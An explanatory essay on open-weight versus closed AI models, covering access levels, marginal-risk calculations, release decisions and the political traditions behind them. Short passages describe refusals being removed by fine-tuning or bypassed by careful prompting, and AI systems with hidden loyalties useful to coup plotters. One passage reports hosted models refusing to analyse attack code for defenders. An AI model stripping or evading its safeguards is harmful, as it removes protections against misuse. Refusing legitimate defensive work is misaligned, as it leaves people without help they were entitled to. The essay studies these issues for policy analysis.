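# Centralised and Decentralised AI: Open-Weight Models, Political Divisions and the Debate over Releasing Weights

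## What open weights are, and what it means to centralise or decentralise AI

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run on their own machines and change. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and other people use it through an app or a paid connection. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about which kind is safer and fairer. They disagree most sharply about frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time. People who favour wide release tend to fear that a handful of companies or governments will end up controlling AI, while people who oppose it for the strongest models tend to fear misuse that nobody can stop. Because "open" covers several different arrangements, the term needs careful definition before asking whether the two camps match the political left and right.

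### Weights

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which together determine what it does. A developer starts with a large network of simple calculations whose weights have random values. A program feeds the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next fragment, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The program repeats this over trillions of fragments. The final weights account for nearly all the difference between a useful model and the untrained network.

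Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The finished product is a file, so copying it costs little. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and is a 1.56-terabyte download, as Willison (2026) reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That is a little over four bits per weight, and the download fits on one consumer hard drive.

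Fine-tuning and distillation are two cheaper kinds of training that matter for the dispute. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It does not require the stronger model's weights, so keeping weights secret only partly protects a developer's lead.

Developers also add safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Some are trained into the weights, such as refusing certain requests. Others run outside the model, such as a filter that screens questions and answers.

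### From closed service to open source

Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access. The examples below are theirs except for the last, K2-Horizon. The Institute of Foundation Models, at a university in Abu Dhabi, published this family of six models in November 2026.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; only the developer uses the model | Google's Flamingo |
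| Hosted access | Use the model inside one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| Paid connection (API) | Send requests from their own software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| Paid fine-tuning | Adapt the model on the developer's servers | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Download, run and change the model | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study and repeat the training, within a licence | BigScience's BLOOM |
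| Fully open | The same, for any purpose | K2-Horizon |

The step from paid fine-tuning to open weights has the largest consequences for safety. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the line there because a developer that keeps its weights closed can still update its filters, cut off a customer or shut the system down. With an open-weight model such as Llama 4, a person can fine-tune it at home without anyone's agreement.

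A developer can also widen access to a model over time. In a staged release, it gives the model to progressively larger groups, hoping to find flaws before everyone has a copy. Developers sometimes stop before a full release. Anthropic, for example, withheld its Mythos model from the public in 2026 because of concerns about cyberattacks.

Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition reserves the term "open source" for systems that people are free to use for any purpose without asking permission, to study, to modify, and to share with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not have to publish all the data, but must fully describe the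 source, selection and processing of any data it cannot share. Companies and politicians often use the term more loosely, for every downloadable model.

Most "open" models fall short of this. For example, Meta's Llama models come without training code and under a restrictive licence. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) point out in *Untangling AI Openness* that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also treats "open source" and "open weight" as the same thing, so an American official who praises open-source AI probably means open weights.

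Kimi K3 shows what people get when they download an open-weight model. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, the weights and code repository come under a single licence. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) lists a technical report and extras, including fast routines for running the model on chips and tools for running AI agents at scale. The card offers no training data, so outsiders can test the finished model but cannot repeat its training or check what went into it.

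The downloader also doesn't get complete legal freedom. Willison quotes a clause that requires a business to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it sells access to models and its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. That clause alone would rule out the label "open source", which Moonshot does not use. Moonshot also recommends running K3 on 64 or more specialised chips working together.

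K2-Horizon supplies most of what is missing. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six models released with 380 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training), 21.6 terabytes of training data, logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. For the later stages of training, the team published the programs that generate the data. Researchers can use these materials to investigate when a model learned a behaviour and from which documents.

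### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Nearly every argument about release rests on at least one of three facts: nobody can take back published weights, the developer cannot monitor their use, and anyone can change the model.

Open weights are hard to recall once released. If Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, deletes a file, casual users may fail to find it, but anyone who kept a copy can post it again. Flaws are also harder to fix. The operator of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while people running their own copies of an open model may never install the new version. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, guidelines from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

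This seems to favour waiting, but permanence also has a use. Scott (2026), writing for Truthout, observes that the operators of closed services can raise prices or withdraw access, and a downloaded copy protects its owner against both. The harm from a permanent release may also shrink over time, since an old model adds little once stronger ones are widely available. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. Bengio and colleagues warn that many small additions can sum to a large one, so assessing each release separately can mislead.

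How far a model's use can be monitored depends largely on who runs it. A company that serves a closed model can log requests, notice a pattern of abuse and close an account. A developer can do none of this for copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines, and users can strip out watermarks, the hidden marks that identify AI-made content. Tse and colleagues concede, however, that closed providers have only a limited view of what their customers do with the answers. Some users of open-weight models also never download them, but pay a host, a company that runs models on its own servers, including other developers' open-weight models, and sells access. A host can monitor its customers if it chooses to. Oversight disappears altogether only when people run the model themselves, which for a model the size of K3 takes an organisation with a lot of hardware.

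The benefits and dangers of open weights are hardest to separate when people modify a model. Fine-tuning can remove a trained refusal, and the weights do not include the filters that surround a closed model. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard inside a model survives deliberate changes to its weights. Fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data also sometimes weakens safeguards by accident. Licences forbid some uses, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, doubt that developers can enforce the terms. They cite Meta's models, which were allegedly used in Chinese military work although the licence prohibited it.

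Yet people want the weights largely so that they can change the model. Developers adapt models to minority languages or to medical note-taking. *Open vs. Closed* (Stanley, 2025) describes how the search company Perplexity fine-tuned a version of DeepSeek's R1 to stop it avoiding subjects that the Chinese government suppresses, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Removing this censorship is technically similar to training a model to stop refusing to help build a weapon, so a developer who makes such refusals harder to remove will probably make censorship harder to remove too.

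### The layers at which someone can hold control

AI is centralised when a few companies or governments decide who may use capable models and how, and decentralised when many independent parties can run, change or train such models without permission. *All Watched Over* (2026) likens today's large and costly systems to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s, which came before the personal computer. It treats America's lag in open weights as a bad sign for a decentralised future.

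The comparison with the personal computer is useful, but it overstates what downloading a model provides. The owner of a personal computer had the whole machine, whereas published weights are only one of several layers of AI. Nobel and colleagues split AI into eight components, from computing power to human labour. Five layers matter most in the dispute over release: chips, training, weights, hosting and use.

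Kimi K3 is decentralised at some of these and centralised at others. Anyone can copy the weights. Chips and computing are centralised. Scott notes that Nvidia leads the market for advanced AI processors, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead in renting out computing. Training is centralised too, since Moonshot alone decided what K3 would learn and few organisations could afford to build a rival. Hosting falls in between. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven companies offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price, but the licence gives Moonshot a say over large hosts. Use is decentralised, since each host, and each organisation with its own copy, can set its own rules about what people may ask.

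Training can also be decentralised while access is not. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) explores splitting training into pieces small enough for consumer hardware, so that a network of small participants could build a capable model together, but the organisers could then keep the weights to themselves. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes that outcome as spreading the effort without spreading the power. Similarly, according to *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026), if public computing centres only rationed access to closed models, whoever ran the centre would replace the developer as gatekeeper. It adds that open weights without public computing leave the checking of models to those who own the chips.

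Publishing a model's weights transfers real control, because the developer can no longer decide who uses the model. It does much less to reduce concentration of power, the gathering of economic, political or military control in few hands, where that control depends on chips and data centres. A person's view on one layer is also not enough to infer their views on the others, since someone can consistently want both open weights and strict controls on chip sales.

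### Six releases, 2019 to 2026

The argument returns again and again to a few events.

- 2019: OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator, and then no further open-weight language model for six years.
- 2022: Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions. The Cambridge researcher Harry Law described it as freely available with minimal controls, including on violent and sexual images, and the Democratic congresswoman Anna Eshoo complained about it to the White House.
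- Early 2023: Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to selected researchers under a restrictive licence. The weights leaked, and by Stanley's account they became widely available despite Meta's takedown requests.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. Its licence put no restrictions on what people did with it afterwards.
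- August 2025: OpenAI returned to open weights with two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.
- July 2026: Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 as a paid service in the middle of the month and published the weights by the 27th. Its launch post, *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence* (2026), conceded that K3 still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI changed course twice in this period. After DeepSeek's success, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. Competition from DeepSeek is at least as likely to explain this as anyone's political convictions are.

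### Four tests of whether the dispute maps onto politics

People readily apply political labels to questions about technology, but the labels can mislead. Togelius (2025) gives the example of copyright. He argues that the question of whether developers should pay for their training data does not fit easily on a left–right axis, and that making them pay would probably increase the concentration of power. For the dispute over weights to map onto politics in a strong sense, four things should hold.

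1. Party or ideology predicts positions. Knowing that a person is conservative or progressive should improve a guess about whether they want weights published. Their general mood about AI is no substitute, since someone who dislikes the technology may object to closed companies and to open release alike. Politicians and voters also need separate treatment. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, recalls that American voters sorted themselves into parties only once politicians had made the choice between them clear, so a division could exist in Congress before it shows up in surveys.

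2. Party or ideology predicts positions better than its rivals do. Business interest is the obvious one: a chipmaker gains when thousands of organisations run their own models, and a company that sells access loses when a free equivalent appears. Nationality, profession and beliefs about how dangerous AI will become are others. If party adds nothing once these are known, the political pattern is a by-product.

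3. The pattern survives changes of government and events. A party out of office has reasons to distrust central control that may fade when it wins, and a strong release from a rival country can change minds within weeks. Positions that reverse under such pressure reflect circumstance more than ideology.

4. The pattern appears in more than one country. An American politician who weighs open weights in 2026 is also weighing Chinese competition, and a Chinese official is weighing the success of domestic firms. National interest could produce something in either country that looks like ideology. If left and right divided the same way in places with different industries and different rivals, that explanation would be much harder to sustain.

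## The arguments: danger from spreading AI and danger from concentrating it

The dispute over releasing weights centres on two competing fears, misuse and concentrated power. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of research papers on AI safety and AI ethics, finds that the central disagreement about openness is how much centralised control to accept. Safety researchers tend to focus on misuse, and ethics researchers on power and access.

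A person can reasonably fear both the spread of AI and its concentration. Setting out each argument as premises and a conclusion shows where the two conflict. It also shows that many of the premises are factual claims that could be true of some models but not others.

### The case against release

The argument from proliferation has five premises:

1. Some models can, or soon will, give substantial help to people who want to cause mass harm, for instance with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid.
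2. Publishing the weights of such a model gives that help to people whom a closed service would refuse or catch.
3. Nobody can undo the publication.
4. Defences will not improve fast enough to cancel out the extra attacks.
5. The benefits of publication are smaller than the harm that remains.

The conclusion is that developers should not publish the weights of such a model.

This argument applies only to models that satisfy all its premises, and careful opponents of release have long said so. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) granted that the benefits of open release seemed clearly to have outweighed the risks until then. Its concern was with later, more capable models. Those models are now arriving. In cybersecurity tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026, leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four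 to seven months earlier, as Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical study of release decisions.

The amount of misuse depends on who can run and alter the model. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers who can fine-tune on one machine, professional teams who can rework a model thoroughly, and organisations with resources like the original developer's. Ordinary users don't need to remove the safeguards themselves, because one professional team can do it and publish the altered model for everyone else to download.

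Tse and colleagues accept the objection that most criminals cannot run the largest models, and think the misuse risk from those models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But the difficulty of running them offers limited protection, because developers often publish smaller versions too, as DeepSeek did with six alongside R1, and people can rent hardware or pay a company to host the model. Running an open-weight model can also be very cheap. AISI estimated from advertised prices that one long run on a practice network for cyberattacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

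Closed models also have security weaknesses, and opponents of release overstate their case if they ignore them. Users get past the models' refusals with carefully worded prompts, customers can weaken safeguards through paid fine-tuning, and thieves could copy the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

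People sometimes extend the argument about human misuse to cover AI systems that escape human control. Tse and colleagues leave that danger off their list of risks because they find no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

Because nobody can recall published weights, uncertainty about what a model can do favours waiting, even when the expected harm and benefit look equal. This reasoning assumes that waiting does no lasting damage, but concentrated power can also be hard to reverse. Commey's model accounts for this by including possible one-time losses from closed access, such as political capture of the provider. Closed access comes out best in about 26% of scenarios when those losses are in the lowest quarter of their range, and in about 13% when they are in the highest.

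### Attack and defence in software and biology

Published weights reach defenders as well as attackers, so it matters which side gains more. The answer differs between software and biology.

Software defenders can search their own code for flaws before anyone else does and send a repair to millions of machines, although an attacker needs only one flaw that they haven't fixed. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) judged that open models at that time added little risk through automated searches for software flaws. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them.

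Commey argues that access may not be enough, because a patch protects people only after someone has tested it and users have installed it. Attackers also have work to do, such as choosing a target and staying hidden, but generating candidate attacks often takes fewer resources than validating every patch. Closed models can also fail defenders during an attack. During a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, hosted models refused to analyse the real attack code, and the staff turned to an open-weight model on their own machines.

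Defence against a biological attack is slower because much of it is physical. Companies that make DNA can screen orders, and governments can watch for outbreaks and stockpile vaccines, but vaccinating a population takes time even with AI's help. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found that attackers already have an advantage in biology and suggested that AI may increase it.

But some researchers doubt that information is the main obstacle to a biological attack. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve access to the necessary information compared with the internet, and they suggest that controls on later steps in an attack might be more effective. Models have improved so much since then that those results are weak evidence about a release in late 2026. The argument for controlling later steps still holds, because a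 DNA synthesis company can reject a dangerous order whichever model the buyer used.

A single judgement on all open-weight models is therefore too crude. A model that is very good at finding software flaws but knows little virology helps defenders who can respond quickly, while one with the opposite strengths helps defenders much less. Some victims have hardly any defence, such as real people depicted in sexual images made without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models added considerable risk of this harm.

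### One willing developer is enough

Even if most developers judge a model too dangerous to publish, one that disagrees can publish its own. Suppose ten developers each have a model at some dangerous level of capability, and each publishes with independent probability 0.1. The chance that none of them does is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

To bring the group's total down to 10%, each developer's probability would have to fall to about 1%.

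Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this problem arises even among well-meaning agents. Suppose each developer wants only the common good and makes an imperfect estimate of whether a release would help. The developer who most overestimates the benefit is the most likely to release, so releases happen more often than they should. They propose that agents defer more to the group's judgement.

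The 65% figure assumes that the ten developers decide independently and are equally likely to release their weights. Their decisions are probably correlated, because they read the same safety research and some answer to the same governments. If the decisions were perfectly correlated, the chance of at least one release would fall back to 10%. Equal probabilities are also unrealistic. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model, and if one developer's probability is near 1, a release is almost certain whatever the other nine do.

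*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the theory fits history poorly, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that past experience does not clearly support their principle. Deference also causes errors. Suppose a release would be beneficial, and each of ten developers independently recognises this with probability 0.9. If all ten must agree, the release goes ahead only 35% of the time.

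If somebody else will probably publish, one company's restraint achieves little beyond delay, so the calculation does not show that any single company should withhold its weights. Someone who takes the 65% figure seriously has to argue for rules that bind every capable developer, including those abroad.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that such rules are unlikely to work on weights because weights spread as files, as encryption does, whereas inspectors can find and count centrifuges. It argues that restricting weights alone would push their use into less visible places, so governance should shift to hardware. But Commey observes that American chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

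### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk in six steps: identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily people could defend against it, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

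The idea can be written as a difference. For a model m and a particular kind of harm, let B stand for everything else available at the time, including other models, ordinary tools and defences. Then

marginal risk of m = E[harm | B, m released] − E[harm | B, m withheld],

where E means the expected amount. The same model can have a high marginal risk in January and a low one in June, because B has changed.

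The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain attack. One succeeds if no capable model is public, and five succeed if the new model is released. The release also has benefits. In the table, a benefit of 2 is worth as much as preventing two successful attacks.

| Illustrative figures per year | No comparable model is public | A comparable model is already public |
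|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks if the developer withholds | 1 | 4.5 |
| Successful attacks if the developer releases | 5 | 5 |
| Marginal risk | 4 | 0.5 |
| Added benefit | 2 | 1 |
| Net effect of release | −2 | +0.5 |

With no comparable model available, the developer should withhold. With one already public, it should release, although its own model is exactly the same.

The added benefit shrinks along with the risk, because legitimate users also have the other model. In the table, the benefit falls by half while the risk falls by seven-eighths. If both fell by seven-eighths, the added benefit would be 0.25 and the net effect would be −0.25, so the release would still do more harm than good. The existence of a similar model therefore justifies a release only if a second model is worth proportionately more to legitimate users than to attackers. The developer has to show this, but it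 is plausible in many cases, since an attacker may need only one adequate model while other people gain from competition and a choice of licences and languages.

Commey refines the calculation by asking how much each group gains. Let λ be the rate at which a group finds an adequate substitute while the model stays closed, so that its average wait is 1/λ years. Let q be the model's usefulness to that group. After t years the group still lacks a substitute with probability e^(−λt), so the capability that an immediate release would have added by then is

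ΔC = q · e^(−λt).

Well-funded attackers can steal weights, distil a closed model or buy access through intermediaries. Their λ may be high, in which case release adds little to their capability. If the maintainers of a small software project have no such routes, release helps them a lot, and withholding the weights mostly delays defenders. Release can also help attackers more. If the model is equally useful to both sides, and λ is 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, an immediate release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders at the one-year mark. Casual criminals are a further problem, because they have few substitutes and gain nearly the full q.

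Commey also derives the point at which the verdict flips, using a simplified measure of harm. Take the yearly harm that well-funded attackers would do with the model, and let θ be the share of it that the other effects of release fail to make up for. With a discount rate ρ, release becomes better than closed access once those attackers find substitutes faster than

λ* = ρ · θ / (1 − θ).

Commey uses an illustrative discount rate of 0.35. If the other effects make up for half the harm, θ is 0.5 and the threshold for the attackers' average wait is about 2.9 years. If they make up for a fifth, θ is 0.8 and the threshold falls to about nine months. If they make up for none of it, there is no threshold, and closed access is better however fast attackers find alternatives.

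Commey warns against using AISI's lag of four to seven months to settle the matter, because the date on which a comparable open model appears differs from the time a particular attacker needs to put one to use, and nobody has measured that time.

Commey tested 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with default safeguards came out best in 44% of them, giving selected defenders a head start before publishing in 31%, closed access in 18%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. When Commey widened the ranges of these assumptions, closed access came out best in 32%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that a policy is right.

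A head start for defenders works only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights are released. For a one-year head start, Commey's formula gives a success rate of about 70% at baseline rates, and 11% when defenders are slow and attackers are fast.

Small increases in risk can add up to a large one, and this problem is worst when developers judge each open release against the previous one, which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a "slippery slope". If each of ten releases adds 10% to the risk before it, the total grows to about 2.6 times its original level. Measuring against a fixed baseline, such as what people could do without any AI, would reveal this growth, but it would not account for the nine earlier models that remain available even if the tenth is withheld. A developer deciding whether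 to release one model therefore needs to compare it with what is already available, while a government judging a policy over several years needs the fixed baseline.

Kapoor and colleagues do not offer marginal risk as a complete rule for deciding whether to release weights. It does not show how to weigh benefits against risks, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### The case for release

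The argument from concentration also has five premises:

1. Capable AI will be a major source of economic, political and military power.
2. If weights stay closed, a few companies or governments will control it.
3. People with that much control will probably abuse it, or make mistakes that nobody else can correct.
4. Publishing weights takes a useful amount of that control away from them.
5. The harm this prevents is greater than the harm from added misuse.

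The conclusion is that developers should publish the weights of capable models, and that governments should let them.

Fear of monopoly is the most familiar reason to accept these premises. Konwinski, a technology entrepreneur, argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that AI resembles railways and electricity, which changed who could take part in the economy. His example of the danger is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed course after criticism, but Konwinski remarks that "good intentions are not a governance system" and is troubled that the company assumed the decision was its own to make.

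Konwinski takes hope from the internet, where a few engineers kept the basic protocols open and whole industries grew on top of them. But Stability AI's head of public policy, writing in IEEE Spectrum (2024), cited the internet as a warning, because a few large companies came to control the services people use every day. Open foundations evidently do not prevent concentration among the companies that build on them. Besides publishing weights, Konwinski proposes a research commons in which public and philanthropic money would give independent scientists access to computing on the scale of the leading companies. He explicitly rejects openness at all costs, so a reader can accept his diagnosis and still oppose releasing a particular model.

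Another reason for releasing weights is fear of the state. In *All Watched Over*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak notes that governments have often used threats, some of them real, to take away freedoms. Soviet spies operated in America in the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency faced real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance. Barak argues that, in hindsight, the loss of liberty was not justified. One reply is that a threat can be large enough to justify such a loss, and a pandemic started with AI's help could kill far more people than those spies or terrorists did. Barak, who works on AI safety, accepts that the risks are real and asks for evidence about them and about whether restrictions reduce them.

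The most extreme fear about concentrated AI is that it could enable a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* that the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Seizing power has traditionally required many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some might refuse. AI systems could replace them and be loyal only to the leaders. These systems could also have hidden loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could gain exclusive access to capabilities useful for seizing power.

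Publishing weights would reduce exclusive access if the published model were close to the best that exists. It would do little about loyal AI workforces, since a head of state can download a model and retrain it to obey. It would let outsiders inspect the model, which might expose some hidden loyalties. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, sharing frontier systems with several stakeholders, and government purchases from several independent providers. None of these requires publishing weights. Even the gravest danger from concentration is therefore a stronger argument for sharing control among institutions that can check one another than for open release.

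Supporters of release also worry about single points of failure. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meltdown and Spectre, security flaws that were so serious because computers everywhere relied on the same few kinds of processor. If thousands of services depend on one closed model, they may all fail together. Tse and colleagues show that open weights can create the same dependence, because a flaw in a popular open model passes into everything built on it. Services are more resilient when they use several different models between them. Published weights add to that variety when people modify them substantially, but help much less when everyone runs the same file.

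Outside scrutiny is a stronger argument for releasing weights. Researchers need a model's weights to study its internal workings, and independent testers can check a developer's claims against the model's behaviour. Konwinski likens this to medicine and aviation, which became safer because people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues add that access makes scrutiny possible but does not guarantee it. A closed developer can get much of the same benefit by giving vetted researchers the weights, but it then chooses its own inspectors, a kind of control that worries Konwinski.

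### Whether published weights spread power

The weakest part of the case for release is the claim that publishing weights does much to reduce concentrated control. Barak wants a decentralised future but says that concentration may be the default outcome, because scaling laws, the observed patterns by which models improve with more computing power and data, favour ever larger data centres.

Barak answers that scaling determines how capable AI becomes, but not who controls it. People, institutions and legislators can give up some efficiency for freedom, and build in checks and balances so that no company, government or AI system has a monopoly on intelligence.

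This shows that concentration is avoidable, but it may still happen. Leicht's *The New AI Policy Frontier* describes several pressures towards it: companies expect to earn more from autonomous systems than from tools that assist people, voters may prefer secure incomes to a demanding partnership with AI, and governments dislike giving up oversight. In his account, governments have mostly let technologies decentralise when they recognised their importance too late, and they already recognise AI's importance.

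Scott makes a more radical objection in his criticism of an industry letter supporting open weights. He argues that a published model remains a corporate product, and that releasing it gives workers and the public no say over data, computing, working conditions or how institutions use the model. Companies and government agencies with data centres and private records are best placed to adapt a large model, so he argues that wider access could increase surveillance.

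Scott is right that publishing weights does not redistribute ownership. But a copy that the developer cannot withdraw still matters to a university or a small country, and Scott grants that open weights may give organisations in the Global South some real independence. Whether this limited gain justifies added misuse depends on the model. The gain is largest for organisations that can afford to run their own copy, and smallest for people who would just switch from one company's paid service to another's.

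### The political traditions that supply the premises

The arguments draw on at least five political traditions, which do not split along left-right lines. Libertarians and the anti-monopoly left can reach the same conclusion about releasing weights while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

Libertarians fear state control of AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the greater risk at present comes from government restrictions on open models, which would harm innovation and liberty. The programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2022), hoped that individuals would own AI as they own personal computers. This depended on data being scarcer than computing power, because data is easy to copy, and he wrote that "if AI is just compute, it's already over." He imagined a $100,000 computer that could train a competitive model. Konwinski now puts the full cost of training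 a new frontier model in the billions, so that hope has failed so far, though individuals can still own copies of smaller models that someone else trained. Libertarian premises also protect a company that wants to keep its weights secret, so they count against forcing companies to release weights as well as against forbidding it.

The fear of corporate power comes from the anti-monopoly left. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* addresses people who oppose corporate consolidation and "tech oligarchy", and argues that the path set by the largest companies is not inevitable. The institute's *The Fusing of AI Firms and the State* criticises an alliance between those companies and the Trump administration. It also criticises the administration for deleting government blog posts from the tenure of Lina Khan, a prominent opponent of monopolies. Many of the posts concerned open-source AI and consumer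 protection. Open weights are useful to the anti-monopoly left as a tool of competition policy, but Scott's objection applies fully here, since a chipmaker can profit from open weights and remain dominant.

Anarchists go further and distrust large-scale systems as such. Chalmers traces the history of this view in the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*. In the nineteenth century, Pierre-Joseph Proudhon and Peter Kropotkin argued that concentrated power reproduces itself, even in a workers' state. Lewis Mumford later distinguished technologies that individuals can understand and maintain from those that subordinate people to the system. Ivan Illich wanted to keep tools small enough that people could still live without them, and Murray Bookchin proposed federations of self-governing towns. Chalmers sees their influence in current calls for small, task-specific models owned by communities.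 An enormous model from one company is suspect by those standards, even if anyone can download it.

Chalmers objects that supporters of this kind of decentralisation have not provided the rules it needs. They do not explain who belongs to the community or how to stop an organised minority from taking it over. Someone has to fund shared computers, set technical standards and settle disputes about data, and voluntary agreement provides neither the money nor the authority. dshr (2024) takes a similar view of computer networks in the talk *Decentralized Systems Aren't*, agreeing that the ideal system would have many advantages, including resilience and resistance to takeover, but arguing that history shows it to be unachievable.

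The objection is strong against a commons that its members must run together, but weaker against open weights alone. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model doesn't need an assembly or an agreement with other users. Rules become necessary again when people share computers or when one user's conduct endangers everyone else, as with misuse.

National-security conservatives begin from rivalry between states, which can support either publishing or withholding a model. Publishing a capability that a rival lacks gives away an advantage. If the rival already has an equivalent model, withholding mainly deprives domestic defenders of one. Under Commey's model, control is then the better policy only if the misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh what those defenders and other users lose. Another argument for publishing is that other countries might otherwise build on a rival's models. Other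 conservatives distrust AI companies more than they fear foreign governments. Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, welcomed open models as an end to rule by a "technological priesthood".

Liberal pluralists want those who hold power to answer to more than one authority. Barak's appeal to checks and balances belongs here, as does Chalmers's proposed alternative, which draws on Alexis de Tocqueville's admiration for America's many overlapping associations, the division of powers defended in *Federalist* 51, and Elinor Ostrom's research on communities that manage shared fisheries and irrigation for generations. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements put the users in charge and gave them several overlapping ways to enforce the rules. Applied to AI, this would mean that doctors' professional bodies govern medical uses, while insurers and public buyers set their own conditions. A reader's comment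 on the essay fairly objects that members of a profession may call a technology unsafe because it threatens their jobs. Overlapping authorities help with this only if no single profession can make the final decision alone.

Pluralists can support open weights for most models and state control over the most dangerous few. They should welcome published weights because these let a medical body or university test and adapt a model without the developer's permission. But Chalmers concedes that local institutions cannot handle every problem, and wants states, alone or together, to secure frontier models' weights and set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. For pluralists, the dispute is therefore about which models are dangerous enough to need state control.

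## What companies and researchers say, and what predicts their positions

In July 2026 the leaders of most large American AI companies took public positions on open weights or on how to control frontier models. They drew mostly on the two cases above, and nearly all had money at stake. Their statements are good evidence of what they want governments to do, weaker evidence of what they believe, and still weaker evidence of whether releasing weights is safe.

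Signing a letter in support of open weights is easy, so when nearly every company signs, a refusal is stronger evidence of a company's views than a signature. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company that sincerely favours open weights signs with probability 0.95, and an indifferent one that wants goodwill from software developers signs with probability 0.8. A signature then multiplies the odds that a company is sincere by about 1.2 (0.95/0.8), while a refusal divides them by 4 (0.2/0.05).

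Lobbying costs companies more than public statements do, but it doesn't clearly show where they stand on open weights. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two AI companies together spent a record $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia. In the third quarter, Nvidia spent $2.2 million, Anthropic $2.1 million and OpenAI $1.5 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. Their filings cover subjects from export controls and copyright to 6G networks, so nobody can tell how much of the money went on open weights.

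### The letter of 24 July

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) appeared on 24 July, after reports that American officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. The first version has 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and Mozilla.

The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices. They also expect open weights to increase competition among chipmakers, hosting companies and application developers, and to give customers more control by letting them keep their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models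 can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

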